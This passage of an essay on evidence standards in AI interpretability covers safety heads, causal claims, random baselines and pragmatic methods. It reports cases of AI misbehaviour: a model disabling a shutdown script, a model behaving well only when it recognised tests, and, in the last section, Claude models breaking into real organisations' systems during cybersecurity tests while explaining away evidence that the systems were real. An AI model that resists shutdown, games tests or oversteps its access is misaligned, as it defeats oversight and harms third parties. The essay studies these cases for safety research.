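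The strongest evidence for safety heads is that changing one early head in Llama-2 makes the model answer many requests it normally refuses, while changing most other heads does not. The head's attention pattern therefore matters in that model, but this doesn't show that the head carries refusal. Since Zhou and Huang both used Llama-2, researchers could test whether it does by applying both of Zhou's methods to both lists of heads, with matched random heads and the same judge. If removing the early head's output left refusal intact but replacing its attention pattern did not, the head would be better described as a place where the model is easy to disrupt.

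## What standard of evidence should a safety diagnosis meet?

Studies of safety heads sometimes claim more than their experiments support. Yan and colleagues, for example, measured a probe score but reported a fall in refusal rates. Several recent proposals are meant to prevent this by having researchers state their assumptions, define their claims exactly or test them against alternatives. Google DeepMind's interpretability team puts less weight on explanation and judges a method by whether it helps with a measurable task.

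### Stating the claim and what it assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers that trace the behaviour of neural networks to internal components. They looked for identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which an experiment supports its causal claim. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed some in passing, and four stated none. Five papers treated a good score on some measure, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as enough to support a causal claim, and three others came close.

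A score shows what changed in an experiment, but attributing that change to one mechanism rather than another depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the patched components must include every route that matters, patching must not switch on a route that is normally dormant, and the measured outcome must reflect the behaviour being studied. They describe a case from 2024 where the second assumption is in doubt. Patching a direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

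Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions. That finding adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't contain such a section. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 papers relied on a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, though they say their proposal doesn't depend on the exact figure.

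Lin and Liu propose that a paper's abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should number the assumptions and give reasons to believe each one. For each core assumption, it should also report a test, show how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false, or name a finding that would count against it. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate. Naming a finding that would count against an assumption is probably the hardest part to fake. For example, an engineer who boosts attention to threats would have to write that the diagnosis fails if the same boost makes the guard model flag harmless passages.

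Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to start with a more exact claim. A researcher should name the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. They should also name the intervention class, which is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

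Suppose an engineer says, "The guard model missed the threat because it paid too little attention to it." This doesn't specify which change in attention would change the label. The engineer could mean that the label would change if every head gave the threat eight times as much attention, if only a few heads did, or if only the decision token's attention changed. One of these changes could have a large effect while another has none.

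Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how the evidence determines what a researcher can claim. If activations in a layer predict refusal, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations causes refusals, the researcher can say so for the conditions tested, but can't call this the refusal mechanism or expect it to work on new jailbreaks. If a change restores refusal on one jailbroken prompt, the researcher can say it would have prevented that failure, but it might not prevent others.

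Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half used wording that readers could take to mean more than the method supports, such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues call these potential gaps, because some of the words may just be habits of the field.

The engineer can test a claim about one file by running the model on it again with a specified boost to attention. If the label changes to "unsafe", that boost would have prevented the miss, whether or not low attention caused it.

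### Testing against random networks and rival explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some where activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Attribution scores, probes and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

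The paper's simplest remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained model and on $B$ randomised versions of it. If $T$ is the score of the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised versions with a score of at least } T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

In one test, researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT and of 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing. The gap between them and probes on the random copies grew in later layers, but the test could not distinguish the two in any layer. Much of the information was probably already in the words, and random layers did not destroy it. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies. A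 probe that detects harm from a guard model's activations needs the same comparison, because a random network's activations also depend on whether the input contains the word "kill".

The paper lists other comparisons for narrower questions, such as randomising only one block of the network, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. In attention experiments, showing that a boost works better in a trained guard model than in one with random weights is a very easy test, because the random model can't detect threats at all. Comparing it with a boost to random heads in the trained model is a harder test.

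Random comparisons can't help when several explanations fit equally well. The paper gives an example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher tries to explain the model with a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly produces the output, and sets every component outside the circuit to zero.

| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
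|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the full model. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, so reporting "the circuit is A" is an arbitrary choice. Forcing each component to 1 in turn rules out both small circuits. Until someone runs that experiment, a researcher should report that either component is enough.

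The right interventions are obvious here because the model has two parts. In a guard model with 1,152 heads, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations, and the paper treats this as an open problem.

### Judging a method by whether it helps

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out the pragmatic view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. The team has given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now measures its work on proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen to track progress towards a real safety goal. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading a model's written reasoning, and turning to complicated ones only when those fail.

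The team drew this lesson partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed the activations, and learned little about what the features were useful for. It learned more from practical tests. The team had expected probes built from these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

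One of the team's investigations shows that simple methods can be effective. While solving math problems in a computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

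This investigation included an intervention, so the pragmatic view is compatible with causal testing. But the successful repair doesn't fully confirm the diagnosis, because a firm instruction might also overcome a real tendency to resist shutdown. That uncertainty matters little if the aim was to make Gemini shut down, but it matters more for the team's stated question of whether apparently misaligned behaviour has a harmless explanation.

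In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The correction was useful even though the researchers did not have a full account of how the model recognises a test.

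Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations of the model's internals that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings without a random comparison or an estimate of uncertainty.

The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and it recommends testing on different kinds of data. The remaining disagreement is over whether people need to know why a method works before relying on it. Chunking improved detection on long documents more than sharpening did, so a pragmatist would try chunking whether or not low attention caused the misses. Knowing the cause would help predict when chunking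 will stop working, for instance on threats that make sense only to someone who has read an earlier page.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The proposals conflict less once the purpose of a diagnosis is clear. A wrong hypothesis may waste an afternoon of testing, but a wrong assurance to a regulator could put an unsafe system into use.

| Use of the diagnosis | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
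| Suggesting a hypothesis | Where might the fault be? | An observation, described as one |
| Explaining an incident | What would have changed this output? | Interventions on the same input that separate rival explanations |
| Choosing a repair | Does this change prevent failures at an acceptable cost? | Comparison with simpler repairs on new data, including harmless inputs |
| Assuring a regulator | Will failures stay rare in use and under attack? | Varied tests, adapted attacks, stated uncertainty and outside review |

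A heatmap is enough for exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts this work from its requirements because exploration is meant to find hypotheses, not test them. The DeepMind team also limits the time spent, aiming to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if there are no signs of success.

Explaining an incident requires evidence of what mattered in that particular run, but the explanation doesn't have to hold for other runs. Choosing a repair requires evidence that it will work on new inputs, even if nobody knows why it works. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 70 works that connect methods for interpreting language models to ways of making them safer. It notes that most studies of circuits still concern simple grammar or arithmetic, and very few address real safety problems. An engineer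 choosing a repair will therefore often find no circuit to start from, and may do better by comparing repairs directly.

Explanations of a model's internals are least sufficient on their own when the goal is assurance. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he did not see a realistic way for interpretability to provide the "robust guarantees" that some people want from it. A regulator also needs to know how often a system fails, which can't be determined by explaining one failure.

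Developers also choose what to report, a weakness that outside review can address. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. The evaluator METR, which had access to unredacted drafts, examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A regulator assessing a guard model could likewise ask an outside group to choose the test documents and check the results.

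### A worked case with 400 missed threats

Suppose an engineer collects 400 files containing threats that a guard model missed. The engineer boosts attention to the threat in selected heads and runs each file again, then repeats this with the same number of randomly chosen heads. In another run, the engineer removes all the text around the threat.

| Change | Files now labelled "unsafe" | Share of the 400 |
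|---|---|---|
| Boost in selected heads | 26 | 6.5% |
| Boost in random heads | 2 | 0.5% |
| Surrounding text removed | 90 | 22.5% |

The selected heads recovered 24 more files than the random heads, a difference of 6 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.065 \times 0.935}{400} + \frac{0.005 \times 0.995}{400}} \approx 0.0128$$

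and the 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 1.28 points, or about 3.5 to 8.5. The samples are not really independent, because both boosts used the same files. This hardly matters here. If the 26 files include both of the files that the random heads recovered, a calculation for paired data gives 3.7 to 8.3 points, and if they include neither, it gives 3.5 to 8.5.

Similar files would matter much more. Suppose the 400 files contain only 40 different threats, each placed in ten documents, and results for the same threat have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of

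$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

which widens the interval to between 1.2 and 10.8 points. The selected heads still do better, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

The interval also doesn't reflect variation in the choice of random heads, because the engineer drew only one set. Another set might have recovered 10 files. If the engineer drew 20 sets and none recovered 26 or more files, the formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would give a p-value of 0.048. Each random set should also match the selected heads in how much attention it already gave the threat.

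If the 400 files contain different threats, the numbers justify this sentence:

In these 400 missed files, boosting attention to the threat in the selected heads corrected 6 percentage points more of the labels than the same boost in one set of random heads (95% interval 3.5 to 8.5), but it left 374 of the files labelled "safe".

These results don't justify the conclusion that the guard model misses threats because it doesn't attend to them. The engineer still has to run the same boost on harmless passages. If the model then labelled 20 out of 400 harmless files "unsafe", most of the apparent benefit could come from the boost making that label more likely in general.

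Removing the surrounding text corrected at least 64 files that the boost did not. In those files, the other text affected the label in a way the boost did not reverse. The engineer can't divide 26 by 90 and conclude that attention explains 29% of the effect, because the two changes may have corrected different files. The engineer also needs a control for the 90 corrections, like the one Chen and colleagues used, with only harmless text left visible.

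The guard model still labelled the other 310 files "safe" when the threat stood alone. Unless removing the surrounding text damaged the model in some other way, dilution can't fully explain those misses. They make up more than three-quarters of the sample, so an engineer should probably start with them. The model may not recognise these threats however short the file is, and more training examples might help more than any change to attention.

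### What Anthropic's incident assessment relied on

Developers with full access to a model can use its written reasoning as evidence when they investigate a real incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly called the outside systems a simulation in their written reasoning.

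In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and reported a fourth incident. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. In its new assessment, Anthropic found biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It based these findings on the models' written reasoning, their answers to follow-up questions, reruns from edited transcripts and two tools for interpreting activations. It reported no analysis of attention patterns.

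The reruns were the closest equivalent to boosting or ablation. Anthropic stopped a transcript at a chosen point, changed the evidence and let the model continue. In reruns from one point in the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed near 45%. Its stated doubt therefore had little influence on what it did. When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped using its original route in every run, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

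Claude Opus 4.7 might have attacked a real company's website because it doubted that the site was real or because it assumed it had permission, and the edits distinguished between these two explanations.

| Edit to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established real business | 67% |
| Banner on the site saying access is not permitted | 23% |
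| Explicit note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, whereas evidence that the site was real made almost none. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the model's behaviour depended on assuming it had permission. The operator's note is weaker evidence for this than the banner, because a direct prohibition could stop a model regardless of what it had assumed.

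The activation tools contributed much less. One of them turns activations into short written descriptions. It produced a description suggesting a real environment at 44 (19%) of 234 points where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. Anthropic called such results only weakly suggestive, since the tool can invent things. Some descriptions portrayed the model as building a justification to continue, but the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so they may only have summarised that text.

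Anthropic said it trusted the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The July mistake counts against that ranking, because it came from accepting the written reasoning. Follow-up answers also varied with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers it was told would stay private. For claims about what caused an action, the reruns are better evidence, because Anthropic changed one thing and measured what the model did next. But most of each transcript stayed the same, so the model may have continued what it was already doing.

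The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was left out. That comparison can help developers choose a repair even if nobody can say what the model believed, though the false-alarm rate without the reasoning would also matter.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the models' training. It agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
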